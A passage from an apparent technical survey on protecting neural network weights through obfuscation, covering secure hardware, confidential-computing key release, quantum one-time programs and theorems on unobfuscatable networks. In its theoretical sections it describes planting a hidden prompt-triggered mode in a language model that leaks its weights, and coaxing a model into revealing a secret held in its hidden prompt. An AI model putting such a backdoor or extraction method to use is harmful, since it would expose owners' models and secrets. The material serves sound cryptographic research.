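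Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a much smaller one-time program with equally simple hardware would have let two people compute a function of their private data while exchanging far fewer bits than the computation has steps. This was a central open problem at the time. Fully homomorphic encryption solved it a year later, so the result is no longer a reason to think smaller one-time programs are out of reach. But they would still run only once, and someone who buys a language model expects to use it indefinitely.

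### Devices that can be used again

The oldest proposal for a reusable device is a sealed processor with a secret key. Oded Goldreich and Rafail Ostrovsky studied a version that fetches encrypted instructions, decrypts them and carries them out. The program stays small, and the user can run it any number of times. Goldwasser and colleagues objected that the sealed hardware has to do the entire computation and uses the same key at every step, so a single leak of the key removes all the protection.

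Goyal and colleagues showed that a much simpler device is enough for obfuscation. It is stateless, meaning that it stores nothing between queries except its built-in key, whereas a one-time memory must record that it has been used. The device has no such record to erase, so an attacker gains nothing by cutting its power or resetting it. It can't count its uses, but VBB obfuscation allows unlimited runs anyway.

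According to *HOP* (Nayak, Fletcher and colleagues, 2017), the device designed by Goyal and colleagues only has to encrypt and decrypt, check that ciphertexts are genuine, and compute a single NAND gate, since any circuit can be built from NAND gates. In a simplified version of the scheme, the owner encrypts a description of the program under the device's key and gives the user the ciphertexts. The user works through a public universal circuit, sending the device two encrypted bits at a time. The device decrypts them, computes the gate and returns a fresh encryption of the result. It returns the bit itself only at the output wires.

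The program $D$ in the 2001 proof combines encrypted bits in almost the same way as the device. $D$ enables the attack because it is part of the function, so every obfuscated version has to include it. With the hardware, the operation protects the program because it is part of the device and works only on ciphertexts made with the device's key.

The 2001 attack fails against this design. The attacker would have to run the obfuscated $C$ on an input that only $D$ can decrypt, but the obfuscated $C$ needs the device to run. The device rejects $D$'s ciphertexts, and $D$ has no access to the device.

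A stateless device still has to check that the two encrypted bits it receives belong to the same run and to the right places in the circuit. If it accepted any two genuine ciphertexts, a user could combine intermediate values from runs on different inputs and get results that no real run would give.

The security proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions. Some assumption is unavoidable, because someone with unlimited computing power could query a stateless device until they worked out what it contains. The device's size depends only on the desired level of security, so a factory could mass-produce it before anyone has written the programs it will run. The construction also protects the buyer from a dishonest seller. In Goyal and colleagues' example, someone who buys an obfuscated poker program wants to be sure the seller can't rig the cards.

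### Devices that leak

These proofs treat the reusable device as a perfect black box, but real chips leak information through their power use, timing and heat. If a single device holds the whole program, leaking even one bit of the attacker's choice is enough to break its security. The attacker could choose the output of the 2001 attack run on the device's entire memory, which is a single bit that no obfuscator can hide.

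A 2011 construction by Nir Bitansky and others avoids this problem by using several devices that leak separately. The attacker may learn the result of any computation on one device's memory, as long as the result is short, and may control all the messages between devices, but can't apply one computation to all the memories at once. The number of devices and the work they do don't depend on how complex the program is. A user can set them up once and then run programs from different sellers.

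Both reusable designs were theoretical, and both run the program as a circuit, which is slow. Nayak and colleagues instead built a prototype of a complete processor, called HOP, that can run ordinary programs directly, and proved that it meets the VBB definition. The seller encrypts the program, and HOP decrypts it inside the chip and returns the answer after a fixed time, so the running time reveals nothing.

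Most programs need more memory than fits on the chip, and the user can watch everything that passes between the chip and the external memory. Encryption hides the data but not the addresses, and the sequence of addresses can reveal a lot about a program. HOP hides this sequence with oblivious RAM, which replaces each memory access with several that look unrelated to it. HOP also makes these accesses on a fixed schedule. A first design, which appeared to execute every kind of instruction at each step, was about 10,000 times slower than an unprotected processor. The final design was 8 to 76 times slower, depending on the program.

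Nayak and colleagues' proof does not cover attackers who measure the chip's power use or heat, or who deliberately cause faults in it. This matters because a buyer can take the chip to a laboratory and try these attacks. The seller also has to trust the manufacturer not to reveal the chip's key.

### Chips that decrypt a model's weights

Confidential-computing chips are the closest thing to these devices that a model's owner can use today. They decrypt data only inside a protected area that the machine's operator isn't supposed to be able to read. They also provide attestation, a signed statement of which chip and software are running, so an owner can check a machine before sending it the key that decrypts the weights.

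These chips don't meet the VBB definition. Nayak and colleagues note that commercial designs such as Intel's SGX encrypt memory but don't hide which addresses a program uses. This leak may be less serious for neural networks than for other software. A standard network reads all its weights in the same order for every input, so the addresses reveal its architecture but not the values of the weights. Some large models use only some of their weights for each token, so their memory accesses would also reveal which weights those are.

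OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, released an open standard for protecting weights in this way in September 2026. As Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes it, the Weight Custody Manifest keeps a model encrypted until the customer's machine has passed a check:

1. The machine asks a key broker for a challenge that it can use only once.
2. The processor, and the graphics chip if the owner requires it, sign a statement that covers the challenge, a measurement of the running software and a temporary key.
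3. The broker checks the signatures and certificates, and whether anyone has revoked them.
4. If everything matches the owner's conditions, the broker encrypts the model's decryption key so that only this running software can open it.

The owner can withdraw access if the conditions change. Most confidential computing for AI protects a customer's data from whoever runs the model, but OPAQUE's Imran Siddique says this standard "protects the model from the customer."

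The standard is still a developer preview. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 graphics chip, and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The public demonstration uses an ordinary program with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. Its 91 tests check the protocol's logic but not any real hardware, and they skip the cryptographic verification of graphics chips.

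Pogorelec also points out that no change to the protocol can show whether a valid signature came from the chip or from an attacker who had extracted the chip's signing key. With that key, an attacker could make an ordinary computer pass as an approved one, receive the decryption key and copy the weights. Withdrawing access afterwards wouldn't remove the attacker's copy. Researchers have published physical attacks on confidential-computing chips. OPAQUE refers to this research and doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

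How well this protects an owner therefore depends on who has the machine. The protection is much stronger against a cloud customer who can reach the chip only through software than against one who keeps the chip in their own building. But the standard is partly meant for customers who insist on running the model on infrastructure they control.

### Quantum states as obfuscated programs

A quantum obfuscator would turn a circuit into a quantum state, and anyone could run the program by applying a public procedure to that state and an input. The 2001 proof doesn't cover this case for two reasons. The attacker has no program text to read. The attacker also has to use the program many times, and measuring a quantum state usually disturbs it.

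*Impossibility of Quantum Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation of Classical Circuits* (Alagic, Brakerski and colleagues, 2020) shows that no quantum obfuscator can protect every classical circuit either. They assume that learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving certain noisy linear equations, is hard for quantum computers.

An attacker can easily reuse the quantum state. A quantum computation is reversible until someone measures the result, and measuring a result that is certain does not disturb the state. A deterministic program always gives the same output on the same input, so the attacker can run the program, copy the output and reverse the computation to recover the original state.

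The attack also has to run the program on an encrypted input. Alagic and colleagues use quantum fully homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone carry out quantum computations on encrypted data. As in the 2001 proof, their program maps a secret $\alpha$ to a secret $\beta$. It also hands out an encryption of $\alpha$, the public key for computing on it, and a small checking program that recognizes encryptions of $\beta$. Wichs and Zirdelis's method for obfuscating compute-and-compare programs keeps the checker's secrets safe. The attack has three steps:

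1. Ask the program for the encryption of $\alpha$, the public key and the checker, restoring the quantum state after each query.
2. Run the program homomorphically on the encryption of $\alpha$. If the program really maps $\alpha$ to $\beta$, the result is an encryption of $\beta$.
3. Give the result to the checker.

The same answer can have many different encryptions, so measuring one of them in the second step may destroy the state. The attacker therefore collects everything else before this step and no longer needs the state afterwards.

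The size problem from the 2001 proof for circuits also arises here. The public key must be large enough for a computation on the whole obfuscated program, so a program that output the entire key at once might have to be larger than itself. Alagic and colleagues avoid this by having the program output the key in small blocks.

The theorem holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited time. It doesn't affect indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), and it leaves open whether quantum states could protect some class of programs that ordinary code can't. In 2020, nobody knew of such a class. At about the same time, and independently of Alagic and colleagues, Ananth and La Placa ruled out general quantum copy protection, which would use quantum states to prevent the copying of any program. Preventing copying is what quantum states seem best suited for.

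### Quantum programs that run once

The method for reusing a state also rules out most quantum one-time programs. Broadbent, Gutoski and Stebila proved in *Quantum one-time programs* (2012) that, without special hardware, a deterministic function has such a program only if a single well-chosen query already reveals all its other values, in which case the program protects nothing. For example, if a function XORs its input with a fixed secret, one output is enough to work out the secret.

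Randomized functions are more promising, because the attacker can't measure a random output without disturbing the state. In *Quantum One-Time Programs, Revisited*, Gupte, Liu and colleagues (2024) let the user choose the input $x$ while the program chooses the random bits. The user receives a quantum state and measures it in a way that depends on $x$. The measurement yields a random string valid only for $x$ and spoils the state for other inputs. A classical program then checks the string and uses it to compute the output.

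The construction works for all randomized functions if the classical program is an ideal black box. When the program is real code, Gupte and colleagues prove security for a class of pseudorandom functions, assuming iO that resists quantum attacks and the hardness of LWE. They also build signing programs that can sign only one message. But no construction can work for every randomized function in real code. Their counterexample again runs the program on encrypted data.

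"One time" also needs a careful definition, because an attacker can run the program, undo the run before measuring the output, and start again with another input. The simulator must therefore be able to do the same, so the definition limits it to one "effective" query instead of one actual query. *Query-Limited RAM Programs and their Applications* (2026) describes this as an oracle whose record can contain at most one input and its random bits. Undoing a query clears the record, which allows another query.

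This weaker guarantee is meaningful only if the outputs are unpredictable enough. In *On Best-Possible One-Time Programs*, Gupte, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a program whose random output has an even number of 1s for some inputs and an odd number for others. Measuring only whether the number is even doesn't disturb the state, so an attacker can repeat this for as many inputs as they like. They also show, under a plausible assumption about quantum computers, that no general method can produce one-time programs that always leak as little as possible.

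Other researchers avoid these limits by restricting the attacker's equipment. *Towards Simple and Useful One-Time Programs in the Quantum Random Oracle Model* (2026) assumes that the attacker's quantum computer can perform only a limited number of consecutive steps between calls to a random oracle. Some earlier schemes assumed that nobody can store quantum data for long, which means honest users can't keep a program for later either.

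*Quantum One-Time Protection of any Randomized Algorithm* (Gunn and Movassagh, 2024) proposes a similar scheme and names generative AI models as a use. The size of the quantum state doesn't depend on the size of the model, and the model runs on an ordinary computer. The proof requires the outputs to have high min-entropy, which means even the most likely output must be improbable. A long story written with random sampling could meet this condition, but an answer to "What is the capital of France?" would not, since the model gives nearly the same reply every time. A model that always picks the most likely next token is deterministic and gets no protection.

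The proof for the quantum scheme also treats the model as a black box. The quantum state limits how often someone can use the model, but it doesn't hide the weights. To hide the weights from a user who has the model's code, the owner still needs an obfuscator or a sealed chip.

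## Can a neural network be built that cannot be obfuscated?

Yes, because a designer can choose a network's weights by hand, instead of training them, so that the network computes any given circuit, including one from the 2001 family. Since a network with finite-precision numbers is itself a circuit, an obfuscator for all networks would give one for all circuits, which is impossible. A careless conversion, though, can produce a network whose secret anyone can learn by querying it.

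### Gates as neurons

An artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results together with a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with 0, so that $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$. If $x$ and $y$ are bits, then

$$x \text{ AND } y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + y - 1), \qquad \text{NOT } x = 1 - x.$$

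The sum $x + y - 1$ is 1 if both bits are 1, and otherwise it is 0 or negative. A NOT gate doesn't need its own neuron, because changing a weight and the constant in the next neuron has the same effect. An OR gate also takes one neuron, so a circuit with a million gates becomes a network with at most a million neurons.

In the toy version of the 2001 proof, program $C$ outputs 110 on input 101 and 000 on everything else. Two neurons can recognize 101:

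$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + x_3 - 1).$$

The first neuron, $h_1$, computes "$x_1$ and not $x_2$", and the second, $h_2$, combines the result with $x_3$. On input 101, both neurons output 1. On 111, $h_1$ is 0, so $h_2$ is 0. The network's three outputs are $h_2$, $h_2$ and 0.

A single neuron is enough, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - 1)$ is also 1 on input 101 and 0 on the other seven inputs. In the talk *Deep Neural Cryptography*, Shamir calls this a corner function, since the eight inputs are the corners of a cube. One neuron can recognize a 128-bit password in the same way.

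### Shallow networks

Limiting a neural network to a few layers doesn't make obfuscation possible in general. Barak and colleagues can build their unobfuscatable family in TC0, the class of constant-depth threshold circuits, under either of two assumptions. One is that it is hard to factor Blum integers, which are products of two primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The other is the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption. Converting a circuit gate by gate gives a network about as deep as the circuit, so the corresponding networks also have constant depth.

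A threshold gate that requires at least $k$ of its inputs to be 1 is a neuron whose weights are all 1 and whose nonlinear function is a step from 0 to 1. Two ReLU neurons can do the same job. If $s$ is the number of inputs that are 1, the gate's output is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s - k + 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s - k).$$

For $k = 3$, this gives $0 - 0 = 0$ when $s = 2$, and $3 - 2 = 1$ when $s = 5$. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) uses a conversion of this kind to turn a threshold circuit of depth $L$ into a ReLU network with $L$ hidden layers (the layers between input and output). So under either assumption, there is a fixed number of layers for which no VBB obfuscator can protect every network.

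A shallow program is enough, even though the attack on it can take a million steps. The attacker carries out those steps by running the program repeatedly, and each run handles only one gate. The hardest thing the program does in a run is evaluate a pseudorandom function, which it needs to decrypt and encrypt bits. The whole program can therefore be shallow if the pseudorandom function is.

The classic construction of Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali isn't shallow. It processes the input one bit at a time, so a 128-bit input takes 128 steps in sequence. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold found functions that avoid this chain. In their Diffie–Hellman version, the key is a list of secret numbers $a_0, a_1, \dots, a_n$, and the function multiplies together those that the input selects:

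$$f(x) = g^{\,a_0 \prod_{i:\, x_i = 1} a_i}.$$

A toy example works modulo 23, with $g = 2$ and $a_0, \dots, a_3$ equal to 3, 5, 2 and 7. Exponents can be reduced modulo 11, because $2^{11} = 2048$ is 1 modulo 23. The input 101 selects $a_1 = 5$ and $a_3 = 7$, which are multiplied by $a_0 = 3$ to give the exponent 105, or 6 modulo 11. The output is $2^6 = 64$, or 18 modulo 23. A final hashing step turns such numbers into random-looking bits. Threshold circuits can multiply a long list of numbers in constant depth, and this function requires little else. Raising $g$ to a power is also a multiplication, of some of the stored values $g, g^2, g^4, g^8, \dots$

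Chen and colleagues cite a pseudorandom function based on Diffie–Hellman that needs only depth 4, and it is a long-standing open question whether depth 3 is enough. The unobfuscatable program has to be somewhat deeper, because it uses one pseudorandom function to choose the randomness for an encryption and then a second one to encrypt. By a rough count, about a dozen hidden layers should be enough, which is fewer than many language models have.

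Barak and colleagues argue that restricting programs to a still simpler class wouldn't be worthwhile, because a class too weak for their example would also exclude much useful cryptography. This is a good argument for encryption software, but neural networks usually don't need to compute ciphers, so a class of networks too simple to compute pseudorandom functions could still be valuable.

A large quantum computer running Shor's algorithm could efficiently factor integers and break Diffie–Hellman, so the theorem's two assumptions would fail against quantum attackers. Abhishek Banerjee, Chris Peikert and Alon Rosen proposed pseudorandom functions based on lattice problems, and *Information Loss Is All You Need* (Qian, 2026) notes that some of these are in TC0 for suitable parameters. These functions rely on learning with rounding, which hides a secret by discarding part of each answer. Suppose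 the secret is $(3, 5)$, the input is $(2, 7)$ and the arithmetic is modulo 16. The exact answer is $3 \times 2 + 5 \times 7 = 41$, which is 9 modulo 16. Rounding to the nearest multiple of 4 gives 8, so an observer never sees the exact equation that would help them solve for the secret. Using such a function in the 2001 construction gives the same impossibility result under a lattice assumption.

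Qian's own function is also in TC0, and its security depends on the worst-case hardness of lattice problems. But Qian proves only that the function's outputs look random on randomly chosen inputs, which isn't enough here because anyone querying the 2001 program can choose which ciphertexts it decrypts.

### How large such a network would be

The standard cipher AES-128 gives an idea of the size. AES works on 16 bytes at a time and, in each of its 10 rounds, replaces every byte using a fixed table called an S-box. Shamir builds an S-box from 1,024 neurons. Each of the 8 output bits uses 128 corner functions, one for each input that makes the bit 1. The cipher uses $16 \times 10 = 160$ S-boxes, or 163,840 neurons. With 8 weights and a constant per neuron, that is about 1.5 million parameters. The rest of the cipher can be built mostly from XORs, which take two neurons each and add comparatively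 little. A language model with 8 billion parameters is more than 5,000 times as large.

A program from the 2001 family must evaluate its pseudorandom function more than once per run. With 128-bit secrets, the check for $\beta$ decrypts 128 bits, which takes 128 uses of the cipher, and the other operations need only a few more. With AES as the pseudorandom function, the network has roughly 200 million parameters, 2.5% as many as the language model. This network is deeper than the Naor–Reingold version but far smaller.

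The designer could therefore add such a program to a language model as an extra mode that a special prompt switches on. Barak and colleagues didn't consider neural networks, but their method for exposing signing keys would then expose the model. In the extra mode, the network can also output the model's weights block by block, each block XORed with a pseudorandom string derived from the secret $\gamma$. These blocks look random to someone with only query access, but anyone who holds an equivalent program, however scrambled, can extract $\gamma$ and unmask the weights. So for every language model, there is a network roughly twice as large that gives the same answers to ordinary prompts, and no obfuscator can hide the original model's weights in it.

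The attack would take a lot of computation at this scale. It runs the network once for every gate, and 8 billion 16-bit multiplications alone take about $2 \times 10^{12}$ AND gates, even if the obfuscator adds none. The attack is still efficient by the theorem's definition. The version based on fully homomorphic encryption needs two runs, but one of them is on encrypted data, which is very slow.

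### Inputs between 0 and 1

Circuits accept only 0s and 1s, but someone who queries a ReLU network may be able to submit other numbers. The simulator in the impossibility proof has the same query access. If inputs other than 0 and 1 let the simulator find the secret, it can match the attacker, and the proof fails.

The one-neuron version of $C$ has exactly this problem. With bits alone, finding a 128-bit password can take up to $2^{128}$ guesses. Shamir shows that 128 queries are enough if the inputs can be any real numbers. In the 3-bit case, start at the centre of the cube and add 3 to one input at a time:

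| Query | Output of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - 1)$ | Secret bit |
|---|---|---|
| $(3.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.5)$ | 2.5 | 1 |
| $(0.5,\ 3.5,\ 0.5)$ | 0 | 0 |
| $(0.5,\ 0.5,\ 3.5)$ | 2.5 | 1 |

Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in ciphers converted into neural networks. In *Deep Neural Cryptography*, the paper behind Shamir's talk, they converted AES-128 into a ReLU network in the straightforward way and recovered the key in every test.

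AES begins by XORing each message bit $x$ with a key bit $k$. The network computes this as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - k) + \mathrm{ReLU}(k - x)$, which is the distance between $x$ and $k$. An attacker can submit 0.1 and then $-0.1$ in place of the bit. If $k = 0$, the distance is 0.1 both times, so the two ciphertexts are identical. If $k = 1$, the distances are 0.9 and 1.1, and the ciphertexts will usually differ. In experiments with 1,000 random keys, Kim's *Assessing Geometric Security of AES Neural Realizations* (2026) used symmetric changes like these and recovered every key, at all three AES key lengths.

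Forcing every input into the range from 0 to 1 blocks this test, but Shamir describes another. A small change to an S-box's input has no effect if all eight output bits are 0, which happens only when the input is 01010010. The attacker tries different message bytes until small changes stop affecting the ciphertext. If this happens at 11110000, the key byte is $11110000 \oplus 01010010 = 10100010$. Repeating this for all 16 bytes gives the whole key.

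Gerault and colleagues' repair treats inputs below 0.33 as 0 and inputs above 0.66 as 1. A ReLU network can't jump from 0 to 1, so inputs in between could still leak information. To prevent this, the network outputs only zeros if any input lies in that range. Otherwise, it subtracts a correction that joins these zeros smoothly to the cipher's normal output. Anyone can compute the correction without the key, so a query with real numbers reveals no more than a query with bits. The repair adds a fixed number of layers and a number of neurons proportional to the number of inputs and outputs.

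Chen and colleagues had used a similar construction, originally from Amit Daniely and Gal Vardi, to study learning. They proved that if either the Diffie–Hellman assumption or a standard lattice assumption holds, no efficient algorithm can learn every constant-depth ReLU network, even with real-valued queries. (For networks with one hidden layer, they cite an efficient learning algorithm.) The same reasoning fixes the impossibility proof. The simulator can replace each real-valued query to the protected network with a bit query to the circuit inside it, so real numbers don't help it find the secret. The attacker runs the obfuscated network only on bits and proceeds as before.

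These constructions assume exact real numbers, but computers round them. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, recovered the key of the protected AES-128 network with 128 queries, using an input value that the repair fails to turn into a bit. They found such a value in each of four common number formats, including the 64-bit one. Forcing inputs into the range from 0 to 1 before the rounding step stops this attack, but it is not yet known whether the whole construction can be proved secure with finite precision.

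For an impossibility proof, the designer can choose simpler arithmetic. Suppose the network stores every number as a multiple of $1/256$. Then

$$256\,\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac{127}{256}) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac{128}{256})\bigr)$$

is exactly 0 for every $x$ up to $127/256$ and exactly 1 for every larger $x$, because no permitted number lies between $127/256$ and $128/256$. Each input becomes a bit before it reaches the secret part of the network, so real-valued queries are no longer a concern.

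Language models avoid the problem because their users submit tokens. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes how the first layer replaces each token with a list of numbers. The designer can reserve one place in the list to hold 1 for the token "1" and 0 for every other token, so nobody can submit 0.3 through an ordinary text interface. Someone who has the weights can skip the first layer and insert any numbers, but this only helps the attacker, so the impossibility proof still holds. A network that accepts images would still need protection, because a pixel can have many brightness levels between black and white.

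### Transformers

Most current language models are transformers, which pass the whole text through a fixed number of layers to produce each new token. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a constant-depth threshold circuit can carry out one such pass if the number of bits in each stored number grows only logarithmically with the text's length. Under that condition, a single pass is in TC0. Showing that transformers are hard to obfuscate would also require showing that they can compute the unobfuscatable family, because TC0 also contains very simple functions.

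Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that transformers can compute everything in TC0 if the list of numbers for each token may grow polynomially with the length of the text. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, found a similar match with TC0 for transformers that receive extra blank tokens as working space, even when those lists have a fixed length. The TC0 theorem therefore rules out a general VBB obfuscator for both kinds of transformers.

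If the number of bits stays fixed while the text grows, a single pass can compute only functions in AC0, a smaller class whose circuits have no threshold gates and can't take a majority vote over all their inputs. Qian mentions an algorithm that learns AC0 functions from random examples in only slightly more than polynomial time. AC0 therefore can't contain strongly secure pseudorandom functions, and the TC0 theorem doesn't cover these transformers. It is hard to say which case is closer to a real model. Real models do use a fixed number of bits, often 16, but 16 bits are also enough to number the positions in a text of 65,536 tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal stress that their limits apply only once the input is long enough.

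They also construct a transformer that can evaluate any TC0 circuit described in its prompt. Companies often put hidden instructions before the user's text. If those instructions describe a member of the 2001 family, the transformer and the instructions together form an unobfuscatable program, even though the transformer's weights contain no secret.

Generating text step by step makes transformers much more powerful, because each new token becomes part of the input for the next pass. Li and colleagues prove that a transformer of constant depth, even with a fixed number of bits, can simulate any circuit of $T$ gates by generating about $T$ intermediate tokens, each the output of one gate. The numbers attached to each position record the type of the next gate and which two earlier values it needs, so the transformer can look up those values and compute the gate. For example, if the circuit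 computes (NOT $x_1$) AND $x_2$, and the input is $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 1$, the transformer writes 1 for the NOT gate and then 1 for the AND gate.

Transformers that generate polynomially many intermediate tokens can compute every function that polynomial-size circuits can, so the 2001 theorem for general circuits applies to them. For efficient obfuscators, the theorem needs no unproved assumption. Transformers that generate only logarithmically many intermediate tokens still can't compute anything outside TC0.

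The impossibility proof also requires that someone with query access cannot see the intermediate tokens. These tokens are the values inside the circuit, so a user who could read them might learn the secret directly. The theorem therefore applies to a model that shows only its final answer, but may not apply to one that shows all its intermediate tokens too.

### All networks and one network

These results show that no obfuscator can protect every network, but one might still protect a particular network. For example, cryptographers can obfuscate the one-neuron password checker under suitable assumptions, as long as queries are limited to bits.

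The VBB definition is not useful for a single network on its own, because the simulator could have that network's weights written into it. To ask whether an owner's network can be protected, we have to treat it as a member of a class, such as all the networks the same training procedure could have produced. The 2001 theorem rules out an obfuscator for that class only if the class contains an unobfuscatable family.

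## Do networks produced by ordinary training contain such functions?

Networks produced by ordinary training probably don't contain such functions, although nobody has proved it. Training on examples can't find the kind of secret hidden in an unobfuscatable family of functions. A developer can still put such a secret into a network deliberately. Language models are closer to the 2001 programs than most networks are, but they lack an essential part of the attack.

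### What training on examples can't find

Training a network on input-output examples of a function from the 2001 family can't produce a network that computes that function, whatever its architecture. Training is an efficient algorithm, and anyone with query access could collect the same examples. If the trained network computed the function, the trainer could run the 2001 attack on it and extract the secret, which no efficient algorithm can do from queries alone. With the robust families of Bitansky and Paneth, training can't even produce a network that agrees with the function on 51% of inputs.

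This argument assumes that whoever chose the examples didn't know the secrets. An example that shows $\alpha$ leading to $\beta$ would give both away.

Pseudorandom functions, which the 2001 programs use to encrypt, are unlearnable for a simpler reason. Suppose a network trained on examples of a function with one-bit outputs could predict new outputs correctly 51% of the time. On 100,000 new inputs, it would get about 51,000 right. If the outputs were coin tosses instead, it would get about 50,000 right, and chance rarely changes that number by more than a few hundred. Training a network and testing it this way would therefore distinguish the function from coin tosses, which no efficient procedure can do.

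These arguments show that training can't copy a given function of this kind, but they don't rule out that training on ordinary text could create a new unobfuscatable function, with secrets taken from the random initial weights. Such a function seems very unlikely to arise, because training would have to assemble a working cipher and a mechanism for releasing the secret, and nothing in the data would reward either.

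Networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that most reduces the error. This method fails even on some functions that are easy to learn in other ways, such as a parity, the earlier function that checks whether an odd number of the bits in a secret subset are 1. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, prove that gradient descent can't learn a random parity if each step averages over all possible examples and includes a little random noise. This holds for any starting weights, as long as the network's size and the number of steps are polynomial.

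This is because each step depends on the target only through its correlation with the functions computed by the network and by slightly altered versions of it. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. For any yes-or-no function, the squared correlations with all $2^{100}$ parities add up to 1, so they average $2^{-100}$, which is too small to detect through the noise.

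Abbe and Sandon measure this with cross-predictability, the average squared correlation between two functions drawn at random from a class. If the secret subset contains exactly 3 of the 100 bits, the cross-predictability is about 1 in 160,000. With 50 of the 100 bits it is about $10^{-29}$. Their lower bound on the share of wrong answers after training is

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{J}{\sigma}\left(\frac{1}{m} + \mathrm{CP}\right)^{1/4},$$

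where CP is the cross-predictability, $\sigma$ is the amount of noise, $m$ is the number of examples per step, and $J$ adds up the sizes of the steps that training would take on randomly labelled data. For random parities on 100 bits and a very large $m$, the last factor is about $2^{-25}$, or $3 \times 10^{-8}$. So $J$ has to be millions of times as large as $\sigma$ before the bound allows much better than guessing. If each step uses a single example, the factor is at least 1 and the bound usually says nothing.

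Random starting weights don't help, because they favour no input bit over any other. If training fails on a randomly chosen parity, it also fails on a typical fixed parity.

This failure is evidence only about which functions ordinary training is likely to produce. Parities can still be obfuscated, because a few queries reveal them completely. The 2001 family is hard for every efficient learner, so ordinary training seems even less likely to produce one of its functions than a parity.

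### Putting the function in deliberately

These limits don't apply if someone chooses the weights. Abbe and Sandon point out that a developer who knows the function can set the network to compute it. The networks built from the 2001 circuits are made this way.

They also prove that if some efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, then stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can learn it to practically the same accuracy from a suitable starting network. Their version of SGD uses one example per step. The starting network can be designed without knowing which function in the class it will have to learn. Its weights are far from random, because they make the network work like a small computer that uses the weight updates to record the examples and carry out the efficient algorithm. The construction tolerates some noise, and it lets SGD learn parities.

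Abbe and Sandon's result doesn't mean that SGD can learn pseudorandom functions, because no efficient algorithm can. But the starting network could already contain most of one of the unobfuscatable programs from 2001, and training could copy the program's secrets from the data, if the data include them. A network trained by SGD could therefore still compute an unobfuscatable function. Abbe and Sandon conclude that negative results about deep learning need further constraints. A proof that ordinary networks don't contain such functions would have to use something specific to ordinary training, such as random starting weights or natural data.

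### A language model that runs programs

A language model holds memorized secrets and can do some of what the programs $C$ and $D$ do in the 2001 proof. Suppose a model memorized a licence file from its training text, with a random 128-bit serial number $\alpha$ followed by an activation code $\beta$. Given $\alpha$, the model continues with $\beta$, as $C$ does. It can also carry out short programs that a user writes in the prompt, which is part of what $D$ does. Could someone who has an obfuscated copy of the model use the 2001 attack to extract $\alpha$?

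An obfuscated language model is too large to paste into its own prompt, as the simplest version of the attack requires. A model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters takes up 128 billion bits, about 7,500 times the 17 million or so that a million-token prompt holds. The gate-by-gate attack avoids this problem, but it requires a secret key inside the program, encryptions of the bits of $\alpha$, and a procedure for combining encrypted bits. Ordinary training doesn't select for any of these.

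The model also lacks a rule that connects its two abilities. $D$ runs the submitted program on $\alpha$ without revealing $\alpha$, and outputs a secret only if the result is $\beta$. Suppose a user asks the language model to run a program on "the serial number in the licence file", which plays the role of $\alpha$. If the model can recall the number from that description, the user can learn it through queries alone by submitting a program that prints its input. If the model can't recall the number, it can't run the program on it. The proof needs something that the code reveals but queries don't, and neither case provides it.

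A company could supply the rule in a hidden prompt that contains $\alpha$ and $\beta$, with instructions to run each user's program on $\alpha$ and answer only whether the result is $\beta$. That would again be a deliberately built program, and it would work only if the model always followed the instructions. If a user could get the model to reveal $\alpha$, queries would expose the secret and the theorem wouldn't apply.

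The gate-by-gate attack also requires far more reliability than language models have. It needs at least $2 \times 10^{12}$ queries for a model of this size, and the earlier bound on errors guarantees nothing unless each query fails with a probability of at most about $8 \times 10^{-15}$. Language models make mistakes in following instructions far more often than that.

Being able to run code does not by itself make a program impossible to obfuscate. A program that runs any code it receives and contains no secrets can be the same public program for everyone, so there is nothing to hide. An ordinary language model has something like $C$ and something like an interpreter, but no $D$.

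### Which secrets could defeat every obfuscator?

The same reasoning gives a general test for attackers without auxiliary input. A class of networks has no virtual black-box obfuscator if an efficient algorithm can find some fact about each network from any equivalent program, but no efficient algorithm can find that fact from queries alone. The secrets that Barak and colleagues built into their family of functions are facts of this kind.

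The first condition implies that the fact must be a property of the function. Suppose two networks compute the same function, but some fact is true of only one of them. An obfuscator with unlimited time could turn both into the same program, and nobody could then tell which network it came from. A particular obfuscator can therefore leak a fact about the code, but such a leak can't prove that every obfuscator fails.

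However, a property of the function can still be hard to read from its code. One example is the password in a well-obfuscated password checker.

No published theorem appears to apply this test to ordinary trained networks, so the argument below is a deduction from the definitions. None of the five facts below is known to meet both conditions.

#### Architecture

A network's architecture is a property of its code. An engineer can add neurons that nothing uses, or insert a layer that passes its inputs on unchanged, without affecting any output. An obfuscator can turn the whole network into a circuit with no recognizable layers.

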